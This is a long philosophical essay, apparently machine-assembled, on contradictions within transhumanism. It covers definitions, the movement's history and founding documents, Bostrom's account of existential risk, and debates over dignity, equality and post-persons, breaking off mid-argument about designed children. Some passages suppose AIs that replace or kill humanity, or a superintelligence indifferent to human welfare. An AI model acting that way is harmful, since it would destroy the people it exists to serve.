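# Internal tensions and contradictions in transhumanist thought

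## What transhumanism is, and what would count as a contradiction in it

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome human biological limits, such as disease, ageing and the narrow range of human intelligence. It is also a social movement that took shape in California in the 1980s and has since spread well beyond it. Many early members met through cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine will revive them. Cryonics still fairly reflects the transhumanist outlook that death is a technical problem and that people should work on solving it.

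Definitions of transhumanism differ on how far the project goes. The Oxford English Dictionary describes it as a belief that humanity can "evolve beyond its current limitations", especially through science and technology. The entry was announced in *OED adds “transhumanism”* (2008) by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank close to the movement. Porter (2017), in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, gives the movement's ultimate goal as becoming "posthuman". Someone could fit the dictionary's definition while wanting only long and healthy human lives, whereas people who achieved Porter's goal would no longer clearly be people. Much of what follows depends on this difference.

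### Terms

Most transhumanists claim descent from humanism, the secular tradition that bases ethics on human reason, freedom, equality and flourishing. A humanist can oppose torture because of what it does to the victim, without appealing to a divine commandment. *Transhumanism*, an encyclopedia entry by the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022), lists humanism's main tenets: humans have reason and self-awareness, which set them apart from the rest of nature; they make their own laws; and they are responsible for their own future because they have no fixed destiny.

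Enhancement means raising a capacity above its normal human range. *Human Enhancement and Personal Identity* (Brey, 2008) describes a field of medicine and engineering that aims to overcome the current limits of human cognitive and physical abilities. A drug that restores a dementia patient's memory is treatment. If the same drug gave a healthy student a better memory than almost anyone has, that would be enhancement. Enhancement becomes radical when the result far exceeds what any human has had, such as a lifespan of five hundred years.

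A posthuman is a being with capacities so far beyond ours that it is no longer clearly human. A woman who had lived for a thousand years and could hold a whole library in mind at once would be posthuman, and so would an equally powerful machine that had never been human. A successor is any being that takes over humanity's leading role, whether it is an enhanced human, a copy of a human mind running on a computer, or an AI. If AI systems ran the laboratories, the courts and the governments, they would be humanity's successors even if people lived on as their dependants. A posthuman who lived as a hermit would not be a successor, because it would not have taken over that role.

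### From Huxley to Humanity+

Reference works often date the word "transhumanism" to 1957, and some to 1927. In *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, the historian Ingrid Dunér (2025) draws on the British biologist's papers to trace his use of the word to a private note of February 1951, followed by a public lecture in Washington that April. *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016), a French study of the word's origins, also reports that he used it in a 1951 lecture. The French engineer Jean Coutrot had already used "transhumanisme" in 1937 for a union of various humanisms, but he did not have changing human biology in mind.

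Huxley was the first director-general of UNESCO and, from 1959 to 1962, president of the Eugenics Society. He believed that natural selection would produce no more large-scale change and that humans would have to direct any further evolution. His best-known statement is the 1957 essay *Transhumanism*, which the journal *Ethics in Progress* reprinted in 2015. In it he defined the new belief as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", and a few lines later promised an existence "as different from ours as ours is from that of Pekin man", an earlier kind of human (*Homo erectus*). It is hard to see how man remains man across a gap of that size, unless "man" means something looser the first time than the second. Farman notices a related strain in the essay, where Huxley puts humans in charge of evolution but also makes them the vehicle of a destiny larger than themselves. The means Huxley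 had in mind were mild, though. He wrote about education, better towns and techniques of spiritual development, and hardly mentioned machines.

Later transhumanists have mostly distanced themselves from Huxley. Natasha Vita-More, an artist and one of the movement's founders, calls the supposed link a misconception. The historian Alison Bashford sees a clear connection and argues that eugenics has dropped out of transhumanists' accounts of their movement. Dunér, who reports both views, adds that a 1991 glossary in the movement's magazine credited Huxley with "transhuman", a word he had not coined, and credited "transhumanism" to someone else.

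Max More, a British-born philosopher who had changed his name from Max O'Connor, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 with Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow. They named it as the opposite of entropy, the physical tendency towards disorder. Their followers, the extropians, were optimistic and mostly libertarian, and they looked forward to free markets, nanotechnology and thinking machines. In his founding essay of 1990, More urged humanity on "into a posthuman stage" and complained that humanism contained "too many outdated values and ideas", so he plainly did not think he was just carrying an old tradition forward.

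The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and by January 2010 it had been renamed Humanity+. The sociologist James Hughes, who had served on its board for eight years, began a series of essays on the movement's unsolved difficulties with *Problems of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2010). The essays also show how close the movement had come to people working on AI. In the essay on reason, Hughes counted Less Wrong, a blog about rational thinking with ties to Bostrom at Oxford, among the central transhumanist blogs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a frequent contributor to the blog, had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Some writers now distinguish carbon-based transhumanism, which seeks better bodies, from silicon-based transhumanism, which focuses on minds in computers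 and machines more intelligent than humans.

### Posthumanism is a different thing

Academic posthumanism has little in common with transhumanism despite the similar name. It is a family of positions in philosophy, anthropology and literary studies whose adherents criticise humanism, on two main grounds in Farman's account. First, humanists excluded women, enslaved Africans and colonised peoples from their "universal" human, and used the idea to justify how these groups were treated. Second, setting humans apart from nature encouraged them to wreck it. Posthumanists instead treat humans as one part of a web of animals, machines and physical forces that nobody controls. A posthumanist anthropologist might study a farming village by giving its cattle and crops as much attention as its farmers, with no aim of enhancing the farmers.

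Posthumanists tend to regard transhumanists as extreme humanists. The literary scholar Cary Wolfe traces transhumanism to Renaissance and Enlightenment ideals of human perfectibility and rational control, which he wants to drop. *Posthuman Ethics for AI* attacks a "transhumanist hubris" that would redefine, enhance or replace the human. Other critics say that transhumanists have abandoned humanism, whereas these posthumanists say that they have kept too much of it. Both complaints could be fair, since each may concern a different part of the programme, but they cannot be treated as a single objection.

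### Four things that people call a contradiction

Critics, and transhumanists too, use the word "contradiction" for at least four situations. They call for different responses.

An **inconsistency** is a pair of claims that cannot both be true, such as the belief that humanity is certain to reach a posthuman future and the belief that it may well destroy itself first. In his essay on progress, Hughes argues that transhumanists feel this tension because they have inherited both a faith in inevitable progress and a scientific outlook that gives it no support. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defends the claim that progress is unstoppable. More, debating him in 2002, called a fast passage to posthumanity highly likely but declined to call it inevitable, which is enough to avoid the inconsistency. Someone who holds both claims can resolve the inconsistency by giving up one of them, though that may be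 hard to do.

A **trade-off** is a conflict between two goals. Many transhumanists want to end ageing as soon as possible, and many also want to reduce existential risk, Bostrom's term for threats that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. If research is delayed by a year, more people die of old age in the meantime, but rushing a dangerous technology may put everyone at risk. A person can consistently want both goals, but has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

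Some goals depend on an open question of fact. Mind uploading, the reproduction of a particular brain's workings on a computer, is attractive because many transhumanists think that a mind is fundamentally a pattern of information, which silicon could carry as well as flesh. The goal is coherent, but nobody has established that this view of the mind is correct. A civilisation of uploads might keep most of what humanists care about if the view is right, and none of it if the view is wrong. *Contradictions of the Enlightenment* (Hughes, 2011) quotes Bostrom's description of the second outcome, a technologically dazzling society with nobody in it whose welfare matters.

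The last situation is a **dispute** between members. Libertarian transhumanists, strong in Silicon Valley, expect the market to deliver enhancement and want the state not to interfere. Hughes and other "technoprogressives" want regulation, democratic control and wide access. These positions conflict, but disagreement between members does not make a movement self-contradictory.

People often confuse disputes with inconsistencies, and the central charge of contradiction against transhumanism invites this confusion. Farman writes that transhumanists often claim both that humanism is their true heritage and that superior machine intelligence will break with humanity and make it obsolete. He cites Bostrom and Hughes for the first claim, and Kurzweil and Bostrom for the second. Hughes and Kurzweil can disagree without either being inconsistent. Only Bostrom is cited for both claims, and even that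 isn't enough to show a contradiction, because a person may predict that machines will overtake us without approving of it. To establish the charge, a critic has to find someone who holds humanist values, welcomes our replacement, and cannot explain how welcoming it follows from those values.

### Internal and external criticism

Hughes opened his series by distinguishing criticisms that start from premises transhumanists share, which can expose an internal contradiction, from those that start from outside. His example of an external criticism is the complaint that transhumanism threatens the human soul. Most transhumanists do not believe in souls, so the complaint, even if true, does not show that they contradict themselves. His internal example is the charge of "human-racism", which someone might bring against transhumanists who give moral standing only to certain kinds of intelligence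 and feeling. This charge is internal because transhumanists say they object to that sort of prejudice. By the same test, *An Innate Despair* looks largely external. It argues against the materialist view of the person on which transhumanist hope rests, and a contented materialist can read it without finding a contradiction in his own beliefs.

External criticisms may still be correct. If souls exist and uploading destroys them, transhumanism is disastrous but still consistent. Hughes's distinction between internal and external criticism also has a weakness. By "internal" he means internal to the Enlightenment, the broad movement of the seventeenth to early nineteenth centuries that put critical reason in place of religious and royal authority, and he concedes that its thinkers shared only some of its values and disagreed about the rest. An argument can therefore be internal in his sense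 and still rely on a premise that a particular transhumanist rejects.

### Hughes's seven tensions

Hughes (2010), in *Contradictions from the Enlightenment Roots of Transhumanism*, lists seven tensions that he thinks the movement inherited.

1. Reason wears away its own foundations, so a commitment to reason has to rest on something other than reason.
2. Most transhumanists are atheists, yet their belief in the transcendent power of intelligence generates new theologies.
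3. Most are liberal democrats, yet a belief in human perfectibility and in government by reason can serve to justify authoritarian rule by experts.
4. They disagree about the balance between democracy and the market.
5. They expect unstoppable progress, though they know that the future is undetermined.
6. Some hold that one morality applies to everyone, and others that morality is relative.
7. Consistent materialists deny that a person has a discrete, lasting self, and this casts doubt on the point of enhancing that person or extending her life.

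Hughes calls all of these contradictions, but the term is too strong for most of them. The quarrels over markets and relativism are disputes, and Hughes himself describes them as divisions. The worry about rule by experts concerns where a set of ideas might lead, and a liberal democrat can hold those ideas while guarding against that outcome. Reason's lack of a foundation is a problem only for those who claim it has one, and in his essay on reason Hughes advises transhumanists to admit that their first principles are choices. Progress and the self are the most likely inconsistencies, though More's modest "highly likely" seems enough to avoid the one about progress.

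The tension about the self bears most directly on enhancement, since it leaves unclear who benefits. Markets and expert rule matter there too, because they affect who gets enhanced and who makes that decision. Relativism bears on our posthuman successors. When Hughes's essay on the subject came out, a critic at The New Atlantis, a journal generally hostile to transhumanism, pointed out that if no single morality covers both humans and posthumans, it is unclear what powerful posthumans would owe to any remaining "merely human beings." Belief in unstoppable progress bears on obsolescence, because anyone who thinks our replacement is inevitable has little reason to ask whether we consent to it. The new theologies have the same effect if they teach people to regard a superintelligent machine as something like a god. The problem about reason applies equally to all of these subjects.

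Hughes's list touches on the possibility that something else might replace humans, but none of its seven items is mainly about that. He was writing about a movement that mostly wanted to improve people.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

A declaration or manifesto is good evidence of what an organisation was prepared to sign. If two of its sentences conflict, the text is inconsistent. But committees write such texts, often by putting one faction's sentence next to another's, so a member may believe only one of the two.

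Philosophical argument can prove that two claims conflict, but not that anyone holds both. Mathematical models can extend the argument. For example, a modeller can work out what happens after a thousand generations if each one copies the last one's values with a small error, but only measurement can show whether the real error is small. Experiments on AI systems measure things of this sort, but only in current systems and over a handful of steps. Applying their results to beings centuries away is guesswork, though it may be sensible.

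The public statements of well-known transhumanists show where the disputes lie, but the people who publish most are not a representative sample of those who agree with them. Surveys represent that wider group better. They can also show that one person holds inconsistent views, if the same respondent is asked about both claims, which a study of texts by different authors cannot do. Surveys cannot establish which respondents are right, for example about whether an upload is conscious.

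## What the movement's own documents say

*The Transhumanist Declaration*, a page of eight short articles, is the nearest thing transhumanists have to an official creed. Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998), a group of twenty-two that included Bostrom, Pearce, More and Vita-More, wrote the first version. Others revised it over the years, and the board of Humanity+ adopted the current text in March 2009. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) calls the original a "concise consensus statement" and one of two founding documents of the World Transhumanist Association. The other was the longer Transhumanist FAQ.

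### The eight articles

Articles 1 and 2 of the 2009 text are hopeful, stating that people may overcome ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and confinement to Earth, and that some possible futures contain "exceedingly worthwhile enhanced human conditions". Article 3 covers risks, including the loss of most or all of what we value. Article 4 calls for research, careful deliberation and public forums. Article 5 lists what deserves urgent funding: reducing existential risks, preserving life and health, relieving grave suffering, and improving human foresight and wisdom.

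The last three articles are about whose interests count. Under article 6, policymakers should respect autonomy and individual rights, show concern for the "interests and dignity of all people", and consider future generations. Article 7 extends concern to the well-being of everything that can feel, including animals and "any future artificial intellects". Article 8 supports wide personal choice over enhancement, from memory drugs to cryonics.

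The text does not rank these commitments or use the word "posthuman". A doctor who wanted only longer and healthier human lives could sign all eight articles without accepting that anyone should stop being human.

### What changed after 1998

The Declaration began as a draft on a mailing list. Bostrom (1998) set out seven points in *Transhumanist Principles 2.1* on 27 March. Twelve days later, in a message headed *Transhumanist Declaration*, he announced a version that would "have to do for now". Comparing the draft with the 2009 text shows how the official position changed, though the group may have made some of the changes within those twelve days.

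The 2009 text is more cautious than Bostrom's draft. The draft opened with an unqualified prediction that technology would radically change humanity, whereas the 2009 text says only that humanity "stands to be profoundly affected". It omits Bostrom's argument that people are more likely to turn new technology to their advantage if they embrace it than if they ban it, as well as his warning against "ill-motivated technophobia". The draft's only sentence about danger concerned the extinction of intelligent life through a disaster or war, while the 2009 text has an article on risk, which says that "not all change is progress". The claim for personal freedom is also milder. Bostrom had asserted a "moral right" to enhance oneself, but the later authors only "favour" allowing people wide choice.

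The 2009 text no longer mentions humanism by name. The last point of the draft began "Transhumanists support scientific humanism" and went on to call transhumanism politically neutral. In *Re: Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, Tom Bell, co-founder of *Extropy*, posting as T0Morrow (1998), doubted that anyone could defend the claim of neutrality, pointing out that transhumanists should condemn a political movement that banned scientific research. He also thought that the draft read more like policy than principle, and suggested "Declaration" as one possible title. The 2009 text dropped both the humanism and the neutrality, but its article 6, on rights, solidarity and dignity, has no equivalent in the draft. Most humanists would recognise those commitments as their own, so the missing word does not show a break with the tradition. More and Vita-More (2013), in *The Transhumanist Reader*, wrote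 that humanism and scientific knowledge "have proven their quality and value", which is warmer than anything More had written about humanism in his founding essay of 1990.

The treatment of artificial minds changed most. In the draft they appear once, when Bostrom lists "limitations on human and artificial intellects" among the things that technology could redesign. The 2009 version includes them among the beings whose well-being transhumanists advocate, and Bostrom had already used almost the same words in *Transhumanist Values* (2003). A transhumanist who accepts this clause need not want a sentient machine to govern, but can't dismiss its interests merely because it is a machine.

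### More's principles, Vita-More's manifesto and the FAQ

In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) more bluntly called humanity "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence" and wanted science to speed up the move to a posthuman condition. The first of his seven principles includes an indefinite lifespan, and the second combines self-improvement with "affirming our current worth". He seems to hope that humanity will end because its members become something else, without anyone having to die. His description of humanity as transitory sounds indifferent to whether people survive if it is read without these principles.

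More's commitments focus heavily on the individual. Extropians, he wrote, concentrate on transforming themselves and try to improve others only by voluntary means. His earlier principles included "spontaneous order", a libertarian idea that he later replaced with "open society". None of the seven headings concerns equal access to enhancement. He favoured "careful and cautious development" of powerful technologies and, two sentences later, "surging ahead". In that passage he gives no way to choose between them when caution would mean slowing down.

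*The Transhumanist Manifesto* (Vita-More, 1983) began as a short artistic statement of self-creation ("I am the architect of my existence"). Vita-More has revised it three times, most recently in 2020. The current text is mostly about ageing, which she classes as a disease, and about rights. The main right is morphological freedom, which in her version allows people to alter their own bodies and protects them from being forced to. She also calls enhancement "essential for survival" until medicine defeats ageing. The right to refuse enhancement is compatible with that claim only if people may choose not to survive, which she accepts, since she wants them to decide how long they live.

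Vita-More also rejects the idea of a universal human nature, so she cannot base equal rights on it, as many humanists do. She refers instead to personhood or agency, which an AI might also have.

In version 2.1 of the FAQ, Bostrom (2003) describes transhumanism as an extension of humanism. Humanists believe that humans and individuals matter, and transhumanists agree but also emphasise what people could become. Bostrom says that what is valuable about us is our aspirations, our experiences and the kinds of lives we lead, not our shape or biology. If he is right, a being could have everything that is valuable about us without being human.

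Bostrom's posthumans could be heavily augmented people, uploads, or "completely synthetic artificial intelligences". A July 1998 draft of the *FAQ* defined a posthuman as "a human successor that has been transformed and augmented". That definition hardly fits a machine built from nothing, though the draft also allowed for wholly synthetic posthumans. By 2003 Bostrom had removed "successor" from the definition and added a warning that "posthuman" does not imply that there are no humans left.

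Such a wide definition makes some ordinary transhumanist sentences ambiguous. A woman who hopes to become posthuman can't be hoping to become an AI that a laboratory built without her. But if a politician says the future belongs to posthumans, he might mean his enhanced grandchildren or machines that have taken their place. A writer can argue that *becoming* posthuman is attractive and then conclude that a posthuman *future* is attractive, without noticing that the posthumans in that future may never have been people.

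### Bostrom's core value and its conditions

*Transhumanist Values* is the most systematic of these texts because Bostrom ranks the movement's commitments, with the opportunity to explore the "transhuman and posthuman realms" at the top. He starts from human limits: a life of seventy or eighty years, a brain that cannot hold a library, a handful of senses, and a level of happiness that genes largely fix. Just as chimpanzees can't understand human philosophy or politics, we may be unable to imagine what posthumans would care about. He concludes that human ways of living are a tiny part of what physics allows, and that some of the others may be extremely valuable. He considers that serious possibility a reason to develop the means to explore them.

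This is a reason to explore posthuman ways of living, which is weaker than a reason to adopt one permanently. Some of them are presumably miserable, and anyone who could not change back would be taking a gamble. Bostrom recommends careful, incremental exploration, which helps only if people can stop when they dislike what they find. He also holds that some of our present values may be posthuman ones we cannot yet appreciate, so exploring need not mean giving up the values we have. In the same essay he adds that we may prefer future people to be posthuman if their lives would be more worthwhile, whether or not any of us could become posthuman ourselves. Someone who accepted only this last point would have a reason to want successors with better lives, but not yet a reason to expect such a life for themselves.

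The core value comes with three conditions: global security, technological progress and wide access. Bostrom calls global security, by which he mainly means avoiding existential catastrophe, "the most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement" of the project. Technological progress is necessary because ageing and weak memories are hard to overcome without advanced tools. He accepts economic growth as a rough measure of this progress in some cases, but notes that it leaves out fairness, ecological diversity and the quality of human relationships. Wide access means that everybody should, ideally, have the opportunity to become posthuman. He gives eight reasons for it, including fairness, solidarity and the relief of suffering, but also winning support for the project and improving one's own chances. Individual choice comes lower down, among the values he derives from these conditions.

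Bostrom argues that wide access is a reason to develop the technology quickly rather than wait until everyone can share the benefits. About 150,000 people die every day and lose their chance of becoming posthuman, so he thinks that, other things being equal, the technology should come as soon as possible. At that rate, about 55 million people would lose their chance during a year's delay. This is an upper limit, because no technology reaches everyone on the day it is ready. He wants existing people to have the opportunity and rejects replacing them with a new population.

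### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of the survival and potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life", without mentioning humans. Suppose that the last people die in 2300, and that AIs built by their ancestors go on to fill the galaxy with science, art and friendship. The AIs are intelligent and originated on Earth, so Earth-originating intelligent life has survived, and if they flourish, it has kept its potential. By the wording of the definition, there has been no existential catastrophe. This is true whether people gradually stopped having children or the AIs killed them.

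The definition also covers some futures in which nobody dies early. If humanity lived contentedly for a million years under a permanent ban on enhancement, many humanists would call that future a success, but a transhumanist could say that humanity had drastically curtailed its potential.

Bostrom plainly did not intend to make human extinction acceptable. The existential risks he lists in the FAQ include a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) whose indifference to human welfare "could cause our extinction", and he says a superintelligence must have human-friendly values. He also includes a superintelligence that serves only its programmers or their employer. Such a machine need not end all intelligent life, but a great part of "humanity's potential" would be lost, and very few people would enjoy the benefits of posthumanity. Here he has moved from the potential of intelligent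 life to that of humanity. Most disasters would destroy both, so the difference hardly matters in those cases, but it is decisive if successors flourish without us.

Bostrom therefore rules out such a succession on the basis of his other moral views, such as his insistence that human beings are not disposable. People who adopt his definition of existential risk without those views can work hard to prevent existential catastrophe and still regard the end of humanity as acceptable. A critic writing in *Medical Enhancement and Posthumanity* (2008) makes a similar complaint about the transhumanist belief in diversity, which he finds "perfectly consistent with human extinction". This seems logically right, though a belief can be consistent with an outcome without favouring it. Article 6 of the Declaration gives some protection against human extinction, since killing people is hardly compatible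 with concern for their dignity, but it might still allow humanity to disappear gradually and voluntarily.

### Commitments that can conflict

Six commitments recur in these documents: individual choice, the dignity of all people, the welfare of all sentience, wide access, speed and safety. Not every document includes all six. Of the fifteen possible pairs of commitments, at least eight can conflict.

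| Pair | A case in which they conflict |
|---|---|
| Individual choice and safety | A biologist wants to enhance herself with a home-made virus that could spread to other people. |
| Individual choice and dignity of all people | Most parents in a town choose to improve their children's memories, and local employers begin to treat everyone else as inferior. |
| Individual choice and wide access | An intelligence drug is scarce. If the state rations it so that poor people get some, rich people can't buy all they want. |
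| Individual choice and welfare of all sentience | A man wants to create conscious simulated people and torment them for his own amusement. |
| Wide access and speed | A company can sell an anti-ageing treatment to a thousand rich customers now, or spend five years making it cheap enough for everyone. |
| Speed and safety | Engineers could build a superintelligent AI that cures ageing this year, or spend ten years checking that it is safe. |
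| Dignity of all people and welfare of all sentience | A billion conscious uploads would gain more from a valley's land and electricity than the farmers who live there would lose. |
| Welfare of all sentience and safety | Guards keep a possibly dangerous AI confined, although it is conscious and the confinement makes it suffer. |

These are trade-offs, so a person who holds both commitments in any row needs a way to choose when they conflict, and Bostrom offers a few. He would restrict individual choice where it substantially affects other people, which covers the biologist's case. In the FAQ, he prefers taxation and publicly funded enhancement to bans as a remedy for inequality, and he expects prices to fall as they did for vaccines and penicillin. On that view, speed also improves access in the long run. This is less likely if the first people to become far more intelligent use their advantage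 to keep others out.

Bostrom's answer on speed and safety implies more than he spells out. If existential catastrophe must be avoided "at any cost", then even a long delay is justified when it lowers the risk, and speed matters only when choosing between equally safe options. Even a small reduction in the danger would outweigh the 55 million people who might lose their chance each year. The phrase "other things being equal" keeps Bostrom's position consistent, but it leaves his argument for hurrying weak wherever the technology is dangerous. He thought superintelligence was dangerous but also "especially worth promoting", because it could help reduce other risks, such as those from nanotechnology. Whether he should want it soon therefore depends on the factual question of which danger is greater. The Declaration lists both risk reduction and life extension as urgent priorities but gives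 no rule for choosing between them.

The conflict between human dignity and the welfare of all sentience is harder to settle by ranking one above the other. A transhumanist who always put people first could be accused of the "human-racism" that Hughes described. One who judged only by total welfare would have to move the farmers out of their valley, and might also have to accept a world in which happier minds had entirely replaced humans.

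### How much a declaration can show

The people who wrote these texts disagreed with one another, and the wording reflects it. In his April 1998 message announcing the Declaration, Bostrom also revised his one-sentence definition of transhumanism after reading Anders Sandberg's. Michael Lee Bowling replied that human evolution should be directed "by the individual, for the individual" (quoted in den Otter, 1998, *Re: Transhumanist Declaration*). Kathryn Aegis, a feminist and disability rights activist, returned to the futurist FM-2030's writing about "transhumans". In another reply under the same heading, Aegis (1998) concluded that the group had moved away from his definition and was "struggling to articulate" a new one.

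An unranked list of commitments suits a group like this. Pearce is a utilitarian who wants to abolish suffering in humans and other animals, and article 7 closely matches his view. More did not offer his own principles as "universal values", and article 8 fits him better. Both could sign the whole Declaration because it didn't require either to give way. The Mormon Transhumanist Association endorses it too, and its commentary, *Humanity+ and the Transhumanist Declaration*, states that nobody needs a secular worldview to embrace it. If Mormons and atheist extropians can both accept the text, readers can't learn much from it about either group's reasons.

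The documents by single authors are more coherent, but they are evidence of fewer people's views. According to *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, more than fifty people commented on drafts of the first FAQ and several others contributed major parts, but Bostrom produced it. He alone wrote *Transhumanist Values*. Most members of the movement wrote none of these texts. Members who endorse the Declaration have shown that they value both longer lives and the reduction of existential risk, but someone would have to ask them which they would give up for the other.

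## Enhancement against equality, dignity and free choice

Transhumanists promise to respect everyone's dignity and to let individuals decide whether to enhance themselves. Critics doubt that they can keep either promise. In 2004 the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight prominent writers to name the idea that most threatened humanity. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama chose transhumanism and warned that its first victim might be equality (Fukuyama, 2004).

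### Equal rights and the human essence

Fukuyama's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People have equal rights because they share a human essence, which matters more than differences in skin colour, beauty or intelligence.
2. Transhumanists want to modify that essence.
3. If some people modify it and others don't, the two groups will no longer share it.
4. The two groups will then have no common basis for equal rights.

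If all of this is right, transhumanists are inconsistent, because they profess equal dignity while planning to destroy its basis. Bostrom replied the same year, mainly attacking the first premise. Fukuyama never says clearly what the essence is, which he calls "Factor X" in his book *Our Posthuman Future*. If Factor X is the ability to reason and make moral choices, a woman who doubles her intelligence still has it. If it is a particular set of genes, it is hard to see why they should matter so much morally.

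Fukuyama also fears that ordinary people would lose standing once superior beings arrived. Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, answers that moral recognition is not a fixed quantity. Western societies extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to non-white people, and nobody else lost theirs as a result. This is a good answer to the claim that admitting newcomers must lower the standing of existing members, but it is weaker as a prediction about posthumans. Women had always been the equals of men, so admitting them corrected a mistake, whereas posthumans would be more capable than the people admitting them.

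Bostrom separates dignity as moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as a kind of excellence that people have to different degrees. The bioethicist Leon Kass worries mostly about the second. He thinks that people who master their own nature will end up enfeebled and drugged, like the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and that "Promethean man will become a contented cow". Bostrom points out that Huxley's citizens are not posthuman. Their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them and discouraged independent thought, which is the opposite of what transhumanists propose.

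That refutes Kass's claim that degradation is inevitable, but people might still choose it freely. Bostrom accepts that some would, and recommends education and persuasion rather than a ban. *Commentary on Bostrom*, in The New Atlantis, criticizes a later Bostrom essay for borrowing the philosopher Aurel Kolnai's account of dignity as a quality while ignoring Kolnai's warnings against such a posthuman world. Whether enhanced people would mostly live nobler or shallower lives is a factual question that nobody can answer yet.

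Some critics also fear that enhancement could lead to violence. The lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed treating inheritable genetic modification as a crime against humanity, because posthumans might enslave or slaughter ordinary people, or ordinary people might strike first. Bostrom replies that the tallest ninety per cent of the population could already gang up on the shortest tenth, but they don't. He expects a continuum of differently enhanced people rather than two distinct species. But the tall are only slightly stronger than the short, who can also vote, call the police and buy guns. Laws that work among people of roughly similar power may not restrain someone a thousand times as powerful. Bostrom partly concedes this when he says that anyone creating a being capable of taking over the planet must first ensure that it has humane inclinations.

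### Whether posthumans could outrank persons

Transhumanists who reject "human-racism" cannot say that people are equal simply because they are all human. In *Humanism for personhood*, published by IEET, Hughes bases rights on personhood, which depends on capacities for thought and feeling. Enhanced people, and perhaps some machines, could then qualify for equal rights. But if a being's moral status comes from its capacities, greater capacities might give it higher status.

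The philosopher Allen Buchanan says enhanced people would not have a higher moral status than other people. On his view personhood is a threshold, and everyone who has the characteristics needed to be a person has the same moral status, just as a driver who barely passes the test gets the same licence as one with a perfect score. Enhancement could make a chimpanzee a person, but it could not raise the moral status of someone who is already a person, even if it made her cleverer.

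On the graded view, status can keep rising with capacities. Its supporters note that most people already rank persons above rats, and that the idea of a threshold allows for a second, higher one. Philosophers call beings above the second threshold "post-persons" and those between the two "mere persons". Buchanan doubts that any characteristic could confer this higher status. Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, replies that we shouldn't expect to be able to name one. If higher status depends on cognitive powers we lack, we could no more describe them than a rat could describe moral reasoning. Because we know of several levels of status below our own, he infers that there are probably some above it.

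His inference is hard to assess. A pattern of a few steps up to personhood is weak evidence that further steps exist. But if post-persons were possible, we should expect to be unable to imagine them, so our failure to do so does little to support Buchanan.

Whether greater mental capacities give someone higher moral status could determine whom a rescuer should save. In a hypothetical case, a ferry is sinking and a rescuer can reach only one of two cabins. Maria, an ordinary teacher, is in one, and Ada, a posthuman far beyond her in every mental capacity, is in the other. Each would live ten more years if rescued and would enjoy them equally. On the threshold view, their claims are equal, and the rescuer might as well toss a coin. If Ada's greater capacities give her higher status, the rescuer should save her.

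If there are five teachers in Maria's cabin, the threshold view favours saving them. On the graded view, the choice depends on how much more Ada counts. If each teacher's claim has a weight of 1 and Ada's has a weight of *w*, a rescuer who simply adds up the claims saves Ada whenever *w* is greater than 5, but there is no agreed way to work out *w*.

The threshold view protects Maria less than it appears to. Suppose Ada would live another thousand years and Maria another thirty. A rescuer who thinks them equal in status may still save Ada because she has more to lose, just as some doctors would give a scarce organ to a patient of twenty rather than one of ninety. Equal status also doesn't guarantee all the same rights. Children have the same basic standing as adults but cannot vote or sign contracts, and posthumans might one day say that ordinary adults are no longer competent to do these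 things either.

The threshold matters most in cases of harm. If Ada needs a new liver, the threshold view forbids a surgeon from killing Maria to get one. On the graded view, this might be permissible, just as many people think it permissible to kill a pig for its heart valves. Agar bases his case against radical enhancement on this possibility.

1. Enhancement might produce post-persons.
2. If they existed, it would sometimes be permissible to sacrifice mere persons for their benefit.
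3. Nobody has a duty to create post-persons, and a being who never exists has no unmet needs.
4. It is therefore wrong to risk creating them.

Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, thinks that Buchanan's response to such worries fails, but offers another. Ordinary people might become less immune to permissible harm and still be no worse off overall. If post-persons cured cancer, for example, Maria might accept a one-in-a-million chance that they would sacrifice her, because the cure would lower her risk of an early death by far more. Many humanists would object even if she were better off. They think that people have a right not to be used as material for others, and an average benefit does not remove the complaint of the person who is sacrificed.

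Transhumanists therefore need something like Buchanan's threshold more than their opponents do. A transhumanist who holds the graded view cannot consistently believe that posthumans and ordinary people would be equals. The threshold view is consistent with that belief, but it depends on an open ethical question, which no measurement of posthumans' abilities could settle.

### Who gets enhanced

People with equal moral status can still have very unequal lives. Fukuyama asks what would happen to citizens of the poorest countries, who are likely to be the last to get any enhancement. Transhumanists disagree about what to do. In *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, another IEET essay, Hughes says that most transhumanists had been libertarians until very recently, and that defenders of biotechnology had therefore paid "scant attention" to equality and solidarity.

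Libertarians argue that adults own their bodies and their money, so the state may not stop them from buying an enhancement or tax them to buy one for somebody else. Like Bostrom, they expect prices to fall. Pearce, who is not a libertarian about suffering, makes a similar forecast in his talk *The Abolitionist Project* (2007). He says radio took fifty years to spread around the world and television twenty, while mobile phones took much less, and he expects genetic enhancement to reach ordinary people quickly too.

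Egalitarians such as Hughes reply that some benefits depend on being first. A late buyer of a mobile phone can make the same calls as an early one, but a family whose children get better memories thirty years after everyone else's may find the good jobs, the best land and the political offices already taken. Falling prices therefore do more to reduce inequality when the product is a vaccine, which helps the recipient however many others have it, than when it gives a competitive advantage.

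Evidence about prices could narrow this dispute but would not end it, because a strict libertarian would oppose the tax even if prices never fell.

### Designed children

Bostrom holds that parents should normally decide which enhancements their children get. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues in *The Future of Human Nature* that this would damage the children's freedom.

1. To be free, a person must be able to see herself as the author of her own life.
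2. To be equal, people must stand in relations that are in principle symmetrical, so that none of them has designed another.
3. A child can argue with her upbringing and later reject it, but she can't argue with her genes.
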